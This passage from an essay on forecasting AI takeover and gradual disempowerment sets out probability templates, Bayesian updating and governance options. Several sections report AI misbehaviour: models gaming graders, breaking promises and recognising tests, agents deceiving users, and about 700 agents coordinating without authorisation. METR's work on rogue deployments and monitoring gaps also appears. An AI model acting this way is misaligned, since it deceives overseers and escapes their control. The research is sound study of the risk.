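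Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore such numbers. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Insurers can use records of accidents by similar drivers, and astronomers estimating the risk of a large asteroid impact can use thousands of small impacts and the laws of physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable past events and no reliable theory, so they must rely on judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, high estimates by AI experts were at least 100 times as large as low estimates by superforecasters.

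A good record on other questions doesn't solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows it too but never forecasts below 1%. The second greatly exaggerates very rare dangers, but showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose the higher end of their range. Selection among the people who work on AI could also push estimates up.

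Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a better justification than a probability estimate of this kind. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring is convincing for small probabilities, where a track record can't distinguish 1% from one in a million. It is weaker against someone who says 30%, because their track record would soon show if they often gave 30% to things that almost never happen. The lack of comparable events is a problem at any probability. But as a commenter on the essay pointed out, the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restrictions are likely to increase existential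 risk, which is also a probability judgement that nobody can check.

The best reply is that governments can't avoid relying on a probability. Carlsmith writes that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even when they make no explicit forecast. For a safeguard whose only drawback is its cost, simple arithmetic gives the size of the bet:

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × size of the loss)

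Suppose a safeguard costs $50 billion and would halve the risk of an outcome that the government values as a loss of $100 trillion. The safeguard breaks even if the probability of that outcome is 0.1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive acts as if the probability were lower, and one that buys it acts as if the probability were higher, even if ministers refuse to name a number.

This reply has limits, because the formula only gives a threshold, and someone still has to judge whether the risk is above or below it. A government might also reject the safeguard because it might not work or would restrict people's freedom. Citizens who have to pay for the safeguard can still ask for reasons. If officials publish each condition with a reason for its probability, instead of only the total, citizens can dispute a single step.

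### A template for all three routes

The template below is for the claim that, on 31 December 2035, AI systems will have irrevocable final authority in countries that together produce more than half of world output. Before filling it in, readers should write down what they assume about laws and safeguards.

All the numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Each percentage applies only if the first condition and the earlier conditions on the same route are true. A future that completes more than one route counts only under the route completed first, so that it isn't counted twice.

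| Condition | Low | Middle | High | Yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared:** by the end of 2032, AI systems can run budgets, armies and computing centres as well as people can | 20% | 50% | 80% | ___ |
| **Takeover:** some of them have lasting aims that nobody intended | 20% | 40% | 70% | ___ |
| They try to take control from governments | 10% | 30% | 60% | ___ |
| People fail to stop them | 10% | 30% | 60% | ___ |
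| Their control covers over half of world output by 2035, and people can't reverse it | 20% | 50% | 70% | ___ |
| *Takeover, multiplied* | 0.04% | 1.8% | 17.6% | ___ |
| **Gradual disempowerment:** in countries with over half of world output, officials nearly always follow AI advice | 10% | 30% | 60% | ___ |
| Officials lose the power to refuse it | 5% | 10% | 30% | ___ |
| Attempts to regain that power fail, or nobody has a way to try | 20% | 40% | 60% | ___ |
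| *Gradual disempowerment, multiplied* | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10.8% | ___ |
| **Handover:** governments of countries with over half of world output choose to give AI final authority | 0.5% | 3% | 10% | ___ |
| They keep no way to take it back | 20% | 40% | 60% | ___ |
| *Handover, multiplied* | 0.1% | 1.2% | 6% | ___ |
| **Any other route** | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | ___ |

The total is the shared condition multiplied by the sum of the routes:

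total = shared × (takeover + gradual disempowerment + handover + other)

The middle column gives 2.3% (50% × 4.6%), the low column 0.07% and the high column 29%. The highest total is more than 400 times the lowest, although the high and low estimates on most lines differ by a factor of six or less. Few people will choose all the low estimates or all the high ones, but the answers tend to be correlated, because someone who thinks alignment is hard will probably also doubt that people could stop a takeover.

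Two checks can catch the errors Yudkowsky describes. The first is to write down a total before filling in the lines. Someone whose first guess was 10% and whose lines give 2.3% should look for conditions they have set too low, or for reasons the guess was too high. The second is to estimate each route in one step. Someone who gives takeover an 8% chance once capable systems exist, but gets 1.8% from its four lines, has probably treated conditions that tend to occur together as if they were independent.

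Two people can also reach 2.3% for opposite reasons. One may expect takeover and think governments would never willingly give up their authority, while the other trusts the machines and expects governments to give it up. A law giving an AI system final say over a national budget would therefore surprise only the first.

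## What evidence would change the forecast

Someone who has filled in the template still needs a way to update the numbers when news arrives. The size of the update depends on how likely the news was if machine succession is coming, compared with if it is not. Evidence is diagnostic if it was clearly more likely under one forecast than under a rival one. Even an impressive result favours neither side if both expected it.

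### How far one observation should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, is simplest with odds. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, because there are 5 chances in 100 for the event and 95 against. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if succession is coming / chance if it is not)

Suppose someone gives succession a 5% chance, then sees an event that had a 60% chance of happening if succession is coming and a 30% chance if it is not. The event is twice as likely if succession is coming, so the odds double from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, and the probability rises to about 9.5% (2/21). If the event did not happen by its deadline, the original odds would instead be multiplied by 40/70, and the probability would fall to about 2.9%. Anyone who would raise their estimate if an event happened must therefore lower it if the event fails to happen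 in time.

A new benchmark record rarely changes anyone's forecast much, because it is almost as likely if people stay in charge as if AI replaces them. The chance of a record might be 95% if succession is coming, and 90% if AI will transform the economy but leave people in charge. Seeing the record would then raise a 5% forecast of succession to 5.3%. A year without any new record would cut the forecast from 5% to 2.6%, but neither side expects such a year.

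Multiplying likelihood ratios works only for independent observations. Three of these, each twice as likely if succession is coming as if it isn't, would raise a 5% forecast to about 30%. But three articles about one incident are a single observation, and three models from the same company may all cheat because of one flaw in their training.

The chances in the fraction are also guesses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, so a single probability is not always the best way to express that risk. In its example, a die has a star on one side and possibly on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere from 1/6 to 4/6. A forecaster can use a similar range for evidence. If an observation is between one and three times as likely if succession is coming as if it is not, the 5% becomes a range from 5% to 13.6%.

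### What two opposing groups said would change their minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed strongly about AI to look together for evidence that would help show which side was right. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) summarises the project, and the full report is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

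The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that the arguments had not caused their changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

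Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. The crux that would do most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance and would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would lower their forecast of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it did not.

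For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. The gap would stay large because their starting points were very far apart. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe was coming as if it was not. That is equivalent to nearly eight independent observations, each twice as likely if catastrophe was coming.

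Some popular topics hardly affected the forecasts. Faster economic growth in the United States would not have changed either group's median, and AI solving new mathematical problems would have changed it little. The sceptics' median was 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it did not, while the concerned group's median was slightly lower if it did. The Riemann proof was a surprise about AI's abilities, but these participants had said three years earlier that such news would hardly change their forecasts of catastrophe.

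Demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, or progress in technologies that could kill everyone, would have shifted the sceptics' views. For the concerned group, the most informative questions were mostly about alignment research. People in both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether others who shared their views changed their minds.

One of the study's questions, which comes close to machine succession, asked participants by what year they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed mainly about what would follow, so evidence about AI's abilities would not be enough to settle their disagreement.

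However, the two dates are hard to interpret because the meaning of "displaced" is unclear. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked in a comment whether it covers people who defer to AI advisers that really serve them, or people who gradually turn themselves into AI. The first case might not be machine succession if people could still dismiss the advisers.

### Finding better questions

In a second project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find more informative questions through interviews. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would significantly change their estimate of the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given that an earlier event had happened. The answers formed a tree, with later events branching off from earlier ones.

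The team turned the answers into 75 questions, each about a possible event. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of the catastrophe. Multiplying out these estimates gives a question's value of information, which is high only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast substantially. The team expressed this value as a percentage of what a forecaster would learn from being told whether the catastrophe will happen.

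| Event | Share of the maximum information |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems take basic civil or economic freedoms from many people in a country | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI system that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
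| Best of the ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.28% |

For events due by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This result helps in choosing what to watch, but the ratings came from only eight people, all fairly sceptical. Even the best question had only about a sixteenth of the maximum possible informativeness. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a public forecasting website, has ten questions from the project, so readers can follow how the forecasts change.

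Both projects concerned events close to extinction, so neither ranked evidence for succession in which people survive. A reader who wants to track all three routes needs indicators for each condition in the template.

### Research automation

The relevant evidence is the share of AI research that agents do without help, and whether people still choose its direction. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, while people set the priorities. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed also suggests that AI is contributing substantially to research.

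These readings are a good reason to forecast earlier dates, but a weaker reason to raise the probability that succession ever happens, because the sceptics in the 2023 study also expected very capable AI this century. A more informative test would be whether people at an AI company could still redirect the research after agents had begun to choose its goals.

### Unintended aims

A model trained by reward might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. These two outcomes are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

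Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate a grader's wishes from those of a company's leaders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, then trained copies of each on invented documents in which the grader and the company's leaders wanted opposite things.

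In one task, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded as training went on. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leaders want honesty, but only 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

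On 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more often on average, while conflicts that did not involve the grader changed their behaviour much less. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, but the results were mixed on the other two. Separately, models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward followed the grader more than the originals did. The effect was large in one model (from 33 to 86 percentage points) and small in another (from 2 to 15).

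This is good evidence that training can produce an aim nobody intended. It only partly supports the first line of the takeover route in the template, because o3 is an old model, its public version did have safety training, and the aim was to satisfy a grader within a task. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to achieve something else later. Only the second kind of model would be likely to behave well for months while waiting for a chance to take control.

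More recent evidence comes from tests of how often AI models cheat, published by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026. In 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

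Gray Swan wants cheating rates very close to 0%, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a 0.8% cheating rate would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance would be 98%.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports an earlier AISI study in which all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so the rates do not show a trend. But AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. That finding counts against the idea that unintended aims must get worse as models become more capable. The wide spread in Gray Swan's results fits AISI's conclusion, unless the models with low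 rates were better at recognising the test.

### When a system suspects a test

Good behaviour in a test is evidence that a system is safe only if a system with harmful aims would probably have behaved worse. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has harmful aims. A safe model would pass the test 99% of the time, and a harmful model that does not recognise the test would pass 30% of the time. A pass would then lower the developer's estimate from 20% to about 7%. If a harmful model would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass would lower the estimate only to about 19%.

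Højmark and colleagues found cases of models recognizing tests in their own work. When the instructions included the conflicting preferences, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. The team chose these examples by hand, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often. Because of this problem, the team taught models about graders through training documents instead of telling them directly.

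Bad behaviour from a model that could suspect a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour, but it can also mislead, because the model may treat an obviously artificial story as fiction and play a villain. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which reviews the evidence for spring 2026, gives little weight to such artificial demonstrations. Agents' behaviour during ordinary work is more informative.

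### Unauthorised action

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, all from before the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent exceeded the task's limits and used some deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the records of its actions, so routine checks could have caught every case.

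The July attack was much larger, with about 700 agents taking part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) traces it to a test that one agent had concluded it could not pass honestly. On 8 July that agent set up the message board that the others used to cooperate, and more than 50 of them posted there within a few hours. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

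Sceptics and believers in takeover could both have predicted the cheating, since training rewards high scores. But few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents, each meant to work alone, would organise themselves for days. The cooperation is therefore better evidence than the cheating for judging the forecast, and it makes it more plausible that a takeover could come from many ordinary agents instead of one superintelligence.

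The agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored, which is less alarming, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But some wanted credentials or infrastructure for the group to share, a small step towards gathering resources. In its spring review, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The July evidence doesn't clearly provide one. It should raise a forecaster's estimate that agents will act together without permission more than it raises the estimate that they will try to overthrow a government.

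### Noticing and stopping

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the most thorough assessment of whether people could stop such agents. METR asked whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them.

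METR concluded that the AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a serious effort to shut it down. The agents were good at engineering but noticeably weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents. METR also found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, though current models would find them very hard to exploit.

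This finding comes closer than any other so far to answering the best crux from 2023. It falls short of a "yes" because that question required agents that could avoid being shut down. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned a new assessment for late 2026. The May report is therefore evidence about the models of early 2026, and forecasters should give it less weight each month.

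The July incident is a second, mixed piece of evidence. OpenAI staff were able to shut down the affected service, but that ability protects people only if they find out in time that they need to use it. Greenblatt adds, from a presentation by OpenAI, that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of the company's own systems continued after 13 July. Unauthorised coordination had therefore gone on for about two months before the attack.

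### Self-sufficiency

The forecast should change with how long machines can keep chip production, power supply and repairs going without human labour. Nobody has publicly shown machines running the whole chain, even briefly.

Evidence about AI self-sufficiency would be unusually useful because some sceptics argued in 2023 that AI would need strong physical abilities, as well as mental ones, to do severe harm. A question about robotics ranked third among those most likely to bring a typical pair of opponents closer together. Progress on self-sufficiency would mainly raise the chance of a takeover that people do not survive.

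### Money, legal rights and decisions

Gradual disempowerment and handover would change who controls money, who has legal authority and whose decisions take effect. Nobody seems to publish regular counts of any of these. The amount of money that AI systems handle is a poor substitute, because a bank can let software trade billions and still be able to switch it off. More informative measures would be counts of assets that an AI system controls and no person can recover, laws that let AI systems own property or hold office in their own name, and official decisions in which someone rejected an AI system's advice.

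The nearest existing question is what McCaslin and colleagues call "administrative disempowerment", the second in the table from the conditional trees. It would resolve yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, for example, or froze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year. These thresholds can be checked, but a dictator could use AI to do the same things while staying in charge. Such an event would be evidence of machine succession only if officials had tried to reverse it and failed.

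No government is currently known to have given an AI system legal authority that the government could not withdraw. The table lists evidence that could change the forecast for each condition. Governments could also write rules in advance that would take effect if such evidence appeared.

| Condition | Would raise the forecast | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Research automation | Agents choose a company's research goals for a year, and staff can no longer redirect them | Progress slows for several years although companies use more AI in research |
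| Unintended aims | A system pursues the same unwanted aim across unrelated tasks for months | New models stop favouring the grader, even in tests they do not recognise |
| Unauthorised action | Agents gather money, computers or human helpers for later use | Complete incident records show fewer and milder cases as agents do more work |
| Noticing and stopping | Agents keep running despite a determined effort to shut them down | Staff at several companies quickly find and stop agents in surprise exercises |
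| Self-sufficiency | Robots maintain a data centre and its power supply for a year without human labour | Well-funded attempts keep failing at ordinary repairs |
| Money, rights and decisions | A large country gives AI final authority over its budget or army | Officials regularly overrule AI advice, and the law protects their power to do so |

### What companies keep private

A year without a reported serious incident is weaker evidence against succession if many incidents go unreported. Suppose a serious incident has a 60% chance of occurring in a given year if succession is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. If companies disclosed every incident, a year with no reports would lower a 5% forecast of succession to 2.6%. If the public learned of only one incident in four, it would lower the forecast to 4.5%.

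Secrecy also distorts comparisons between companies. Of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue, 24 came from public documents. Anthropic had published 21 of those incidents and OpenAI the other three. Anthropic's larger share probably reflects how much it publishes more than how badly its models behave. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

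Outside investigators see more than the public, but on terms they negotiate with the companies. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR let companies remove private information and withdraw without an announcement, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and left. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider very relevant. In return, it got unusually deep access, and no company could veto the final report.

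The investigation of the July attack was narrower in scope. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation, but not how well the safeguards had worked or how far the break-in had gone. A forecaster would need those facts to judge whether people can notice and stop such agents.

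The Decoder reports that METR now wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. More disclosure could make the number of known incidents rise sharply even if agents were behaving better. A forecaster would then need to weigh the number of incidents against the amount of work agents do, and also consider how severe the incidents are.

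### Evidence that should lower concern

The concerned participants in 2023 named several developments that would lower their forecasts. Their median forecast of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2% if, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed that someone had found a theoretical solution. It would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates. Neither event would change the median sceptic's forecast, which was already very low.

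Practical evidence against the forecast could persuade more people. Surprise shutdown exercises would be convincing if the people running them tried hard to make them fail and the shutdowns kept working as models improved. It would also count if AI agents repeatedly failed to keep money or computers they had taken, despite having a real opportunity to do so. Low cheating rates would be stronger evidence if they held up during ordinary work, with no signs of a test.

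Evidence that makes one route to succession less likely can leave the others unchanged. The template's middle column assigns a 30% chance that people fail to stop AI systems that try to take control. Takeover has a 1.8% probability if capable systems exist, and there is a 50% chance that they do, so it contributes 0.9 percentage points to the 2.3% total. If several years of successful shutdown exercises halved the 30% to 15%, takeover would contribute about 0.45 points and the total would fall only to about 1.9%. Most of the remaining risk would come from gradual disempowerment and handover. Shutdown exercises provide little evidence about either, because they do not test whether officials would want to switch the systems off.

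## Deciding what to do while the probability is disputed

Some of the best evidence about machine succession would become available only after AI systems had gained considerable authority. Governments therefore have to choose safeguards while forecasters still disagree about the probability by a factor of 100 or more.

### Acting early with little knowledge

The British historian of science David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. People can change a technology most easily while it is new, when they know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, many people depend on the technology and it is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, as a tension between the conditions for knowing a technology's effects and those for controlling it. Control requires technical skill, administrative capacity,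 legal authority and political support.

A hospital that tries an AI system for scheduling operations can drop it within a week. After ten years of using the system, the hospital may no longer employ anyone who can do the scheduling. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review his work in light of current concerns about accountability in innovation.

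In Collingridge's dilemma, people learn more about a technology as it becomes harder to control. That learning is less certain with AI, because models increasingly recognise tests and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, exploit loopholes in them. People could therefore lose control of these systems without understanding them any better.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice that officials face. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report also mentions that some frameworks respond by adding safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

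### Anticipatory governance

Anticipatory governance is an attempt to live with these dilemmas. Researchers developed much of the approach for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes how a centre at Arizona State University pursued it by studying the social effects of nanotechnology while scientists were still developing the field. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston defines the approach as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible".

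This capacity has three parts. Foresight means exploring several possible futures without committing to one. Engagement means involving the public before the main decisions are made. Integration means having social scientists and engineers work together so that concerns about a technology can change the research.

Guston answers critics who say that nanotechnology is too vague to govern, that the public knows almost nothing about it, and that people who work closely with scientists become complicit in the scientists' overconfidence. The objection about public ignorance applies less to AI, which at least 700 million people were using every week by early 2026. Complicity is a stronger objection for AI because outside testers depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models.

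The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) turns the approach into advice for governments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, advises governments to agree on guiding values, watch for early signs of important technologies, involve the public, keep regulation adaptable and cooperate internationally. It warns them not to let vocal vested interests dominate public consultations. It also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision.

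A city could use a sandbox to let an AI system draft its budget for one year. Officials would record every recommendation they rejected, and the permission would end unless the council renewed it. The city would learn whether its officials still exercised judgement, and it could stop the experiment without passing a new law.

The OECD adds that governance should differ between technologies whose risks are still speculative, such as quantum computing, and those that industry already uses. AI belongs in both groups. Agents that write software are already on sale, so ordinary regulation can deal with them. But nobody has put an AI system in command of an army, so governments have to rely more on foresight and public debate to prepare for that possibility. The framework has no method for deciding how much money or freedom a government should give up for a safeguard.

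### Four ways to choose

Suppose that machine succession would cause a loss of 100 units, and that a government has four choices:

- It can do nothing.
- It can buy a safeguard that costs 1 and removes a fifth of the risk.
- It can prepare, spending 2 on monitoring and on the power to impose a ban later. If succession is coming, a warning arrives in time for the ban in half of cases.
- It can ban the most advanced AI now, which costs 40 and removes 90% of the risk.

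The table gives the average loss, including the cost of the measure, assuming that the monitoring never gives a false alarm. Regret is the difference between a result and the best result available in the same future.

| Choice | Loss if succession is coming unless people act | Loss if it is not coming | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Buy the safeguard | 81 | 1 | 31 |
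| Prepare | 77 | 2 | 27 |
| Ban now | 50 | 40 | 40 |

A government that goes by expected value multiplies each loss by its probability and chooses the option with the lowest total. For the safeguard alone, this gives the same break-even rule as before. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability × 0.2 × 100 is more than its cost of 1, so the threshold is 5%. At a probability of 10%, the government pays 1 to avoid an expected loss of 2. At 2.3%, the total from the middle column of the template, it would pay 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.46. Among all four choices, doing nothing has the lowest expected loss below 5%, the safeguard between 5% and 20%, preparing between 20% and about 58%, and the ban above that.

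A government can follow the least-regret rule without knowing the probability. It chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is to prepare. This suits ministers who cannot agree on a forecast, but they still have to agree on the costs, because the ban would become the least-regret option if it cost 20 instead of 40.

A government that follows a strict form of precaution considers only the worst case and chooses the ban, because 50 is the lowest loss in the first column. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, contains a milder version. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government that follows this version could still reject a ban that is not cost-effective.

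Strict precaution also fails when every choice has a terrible worst case. Supporters of the dominance doctrine, which Amadori and colleagues describe, fear that a hostile country will build superintelligence first and disarm everyone else. In their view, a ban that only one country obeys could lead to a disaster as bad as the one it was meant to prevent.

The last approach is to preserve the ability to change course. It favours preparing, because doing nothing may leave a government unable to act later, and a ban may destroy an industry that takes years to rebuild. But preparing is worth the money only if a warning is likely enough to come in time. In this example, preparing is better than doing nothing if the probability of succession multiplied by the chance of a timely warning is more than 4%. If the probability of succession is 10%, the chance of a timely warning must be more than 40%.

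The evidence from 2026 gives no clear figure for that chance, because OpenAI's staff did stop the agents in July, but only after the agents had coordinated without authorisation for about two months.

### Permanent losses and the price of waiting

The loss of 100 does not account for whether people ever regain control. Suppose each year without control adds 4 units of loss. If people regain control after five years, the loss is 20 and the threshold for the safeguard rises to 25%. If they still have not regained it after a century, the loss is 400 and the threshold falls to 1.25%. A government that gives less weight to future years would arrive at a higher threshold, but a permanent loss of control would still lower it considerably.

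Permanence is also a reason to be cautious about the safeguards. A parliament can repeal a reporting rule that turns out to be useless. An international agency with the power to inspect every large computing centre might be much harder to abolish, and someone could misuse it.

Waiting also has a downside, because the safeguard may remove less of the risk if the government buys it later. Suppose the probability is 8%, so that buying the safeguard now brings an expected gain of 0.6 (8% × 20 − 1). Suppose also that a perfect test will show in a year whether succession is coming, so a government that waits can buy the safeguard only if it needs it. If the safeguard still removes a fifth of the risk by then, waiting brings an expected gain of about 1.5 (8% × 19). If it then removes only a twentieth, the expected gain is about 0.3. Buying now and waiting have equal expected gains if the delayed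 safeguard removes 8.5% of the risk.

Waiting is sensible if good evidence is coming and the safeguard will still be mostly effective when it arrives. Both conditions are doubtful for AI. No test will predict the future perfectly, and a safeguard that depends on people being able to do without AI weakens as they come to rely on AI.

The pace of progress makes delay riskier. If a law takes two years to pass and AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, the horizon will be about 11 times as long when the law takes effect. At a doubling time of three and a half months, it will be more than 100 times as long. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, published early in 2026, Fox told policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than its latest point. Fox extended the slower trend and expected AI to complete year-long tasks in 2031. On the faster trend, it would do so in 2028,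 so a safeguard timed for 2031 could arrive three years late.

### When an "if" becomes a "then"

All these calculations start from a future that may never come. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objects to a habit he found in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A speaker begins a sentence with a mere possibility, but by the second half treats it as inevitable and demands immediate action.

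Nordmann's clearest example concerns research on ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could become immortal, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. Some advocates shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. Another of his examples is the argument that if machines gain more agency, we need to change the criminal law to hold them responsible. He thinks that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who direct it at incredible futures neglect developments already under way.

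Much talk of succession fits this description. For example, the claim "If AI becomes superintelligent, it will run the world, so we must decide now what rights humans will keep" skips several uncertain steps. The break-even rule avoids this error by keeping the probability in the calculation, but a large enough loss can make the probability hardly matter. If someone values the loss at a million units instead of 100, the threshold for the safeguard falls to 0.0005%, and almost any story becomes a reason to act. Officials should therefore ask for evidence of each step in the story before they multiply its probability by an enormous loss.

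Nordmann's logic has held up better than his judgement of what is incredible. He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for asking people to take seriously the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Less than 20 years later, leading AI systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anyone who followed Nordmann's advice on this point would have started thinking about AI too late.

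Roache (2008) makes the general case against him in *Ethics, speculation, and values*. She argues that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientific progress would have no ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical work could not be done. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation lets people raise questions and notice values they would otherwise overlook.

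In his later essay *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann argues that people can prepare for surprises without trying to know the future. His example is firefighters, who train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station because plane crashes and nuclear accidents have both happened. He adds that experts busy imagining future energy technologies failed to notice the rise of fracking, an old idea. He also thinks it is hubris to treat Collingridge's dilemma as a problem that the right timing could solve. Nordmann quotes Guston's reply that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help to perpetuate its injustices.

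Nordmann's distinction helps in choosing safeguards. An exercise in which staff have to find and stop rogue agents prepares them for something that has already happened once, in the attack on Hugging Face, so people can support the exercise without believing in machine succession. A constitution for a world ruled by machines would prepare for something that has never happened. But an approach that relied only on precedents would fail against a takeover that succeeded the first time.

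Nordmann accepts conditional forecasts that draw attention to whether a present trend will continue and what people can do about it. One example is the claim that the Netherlands will be under water if current warming continues. A forecast of succession passes this test if it leads officials to check present conditions, such as whether they can still overrule the AI systems they use.

### Attention and power

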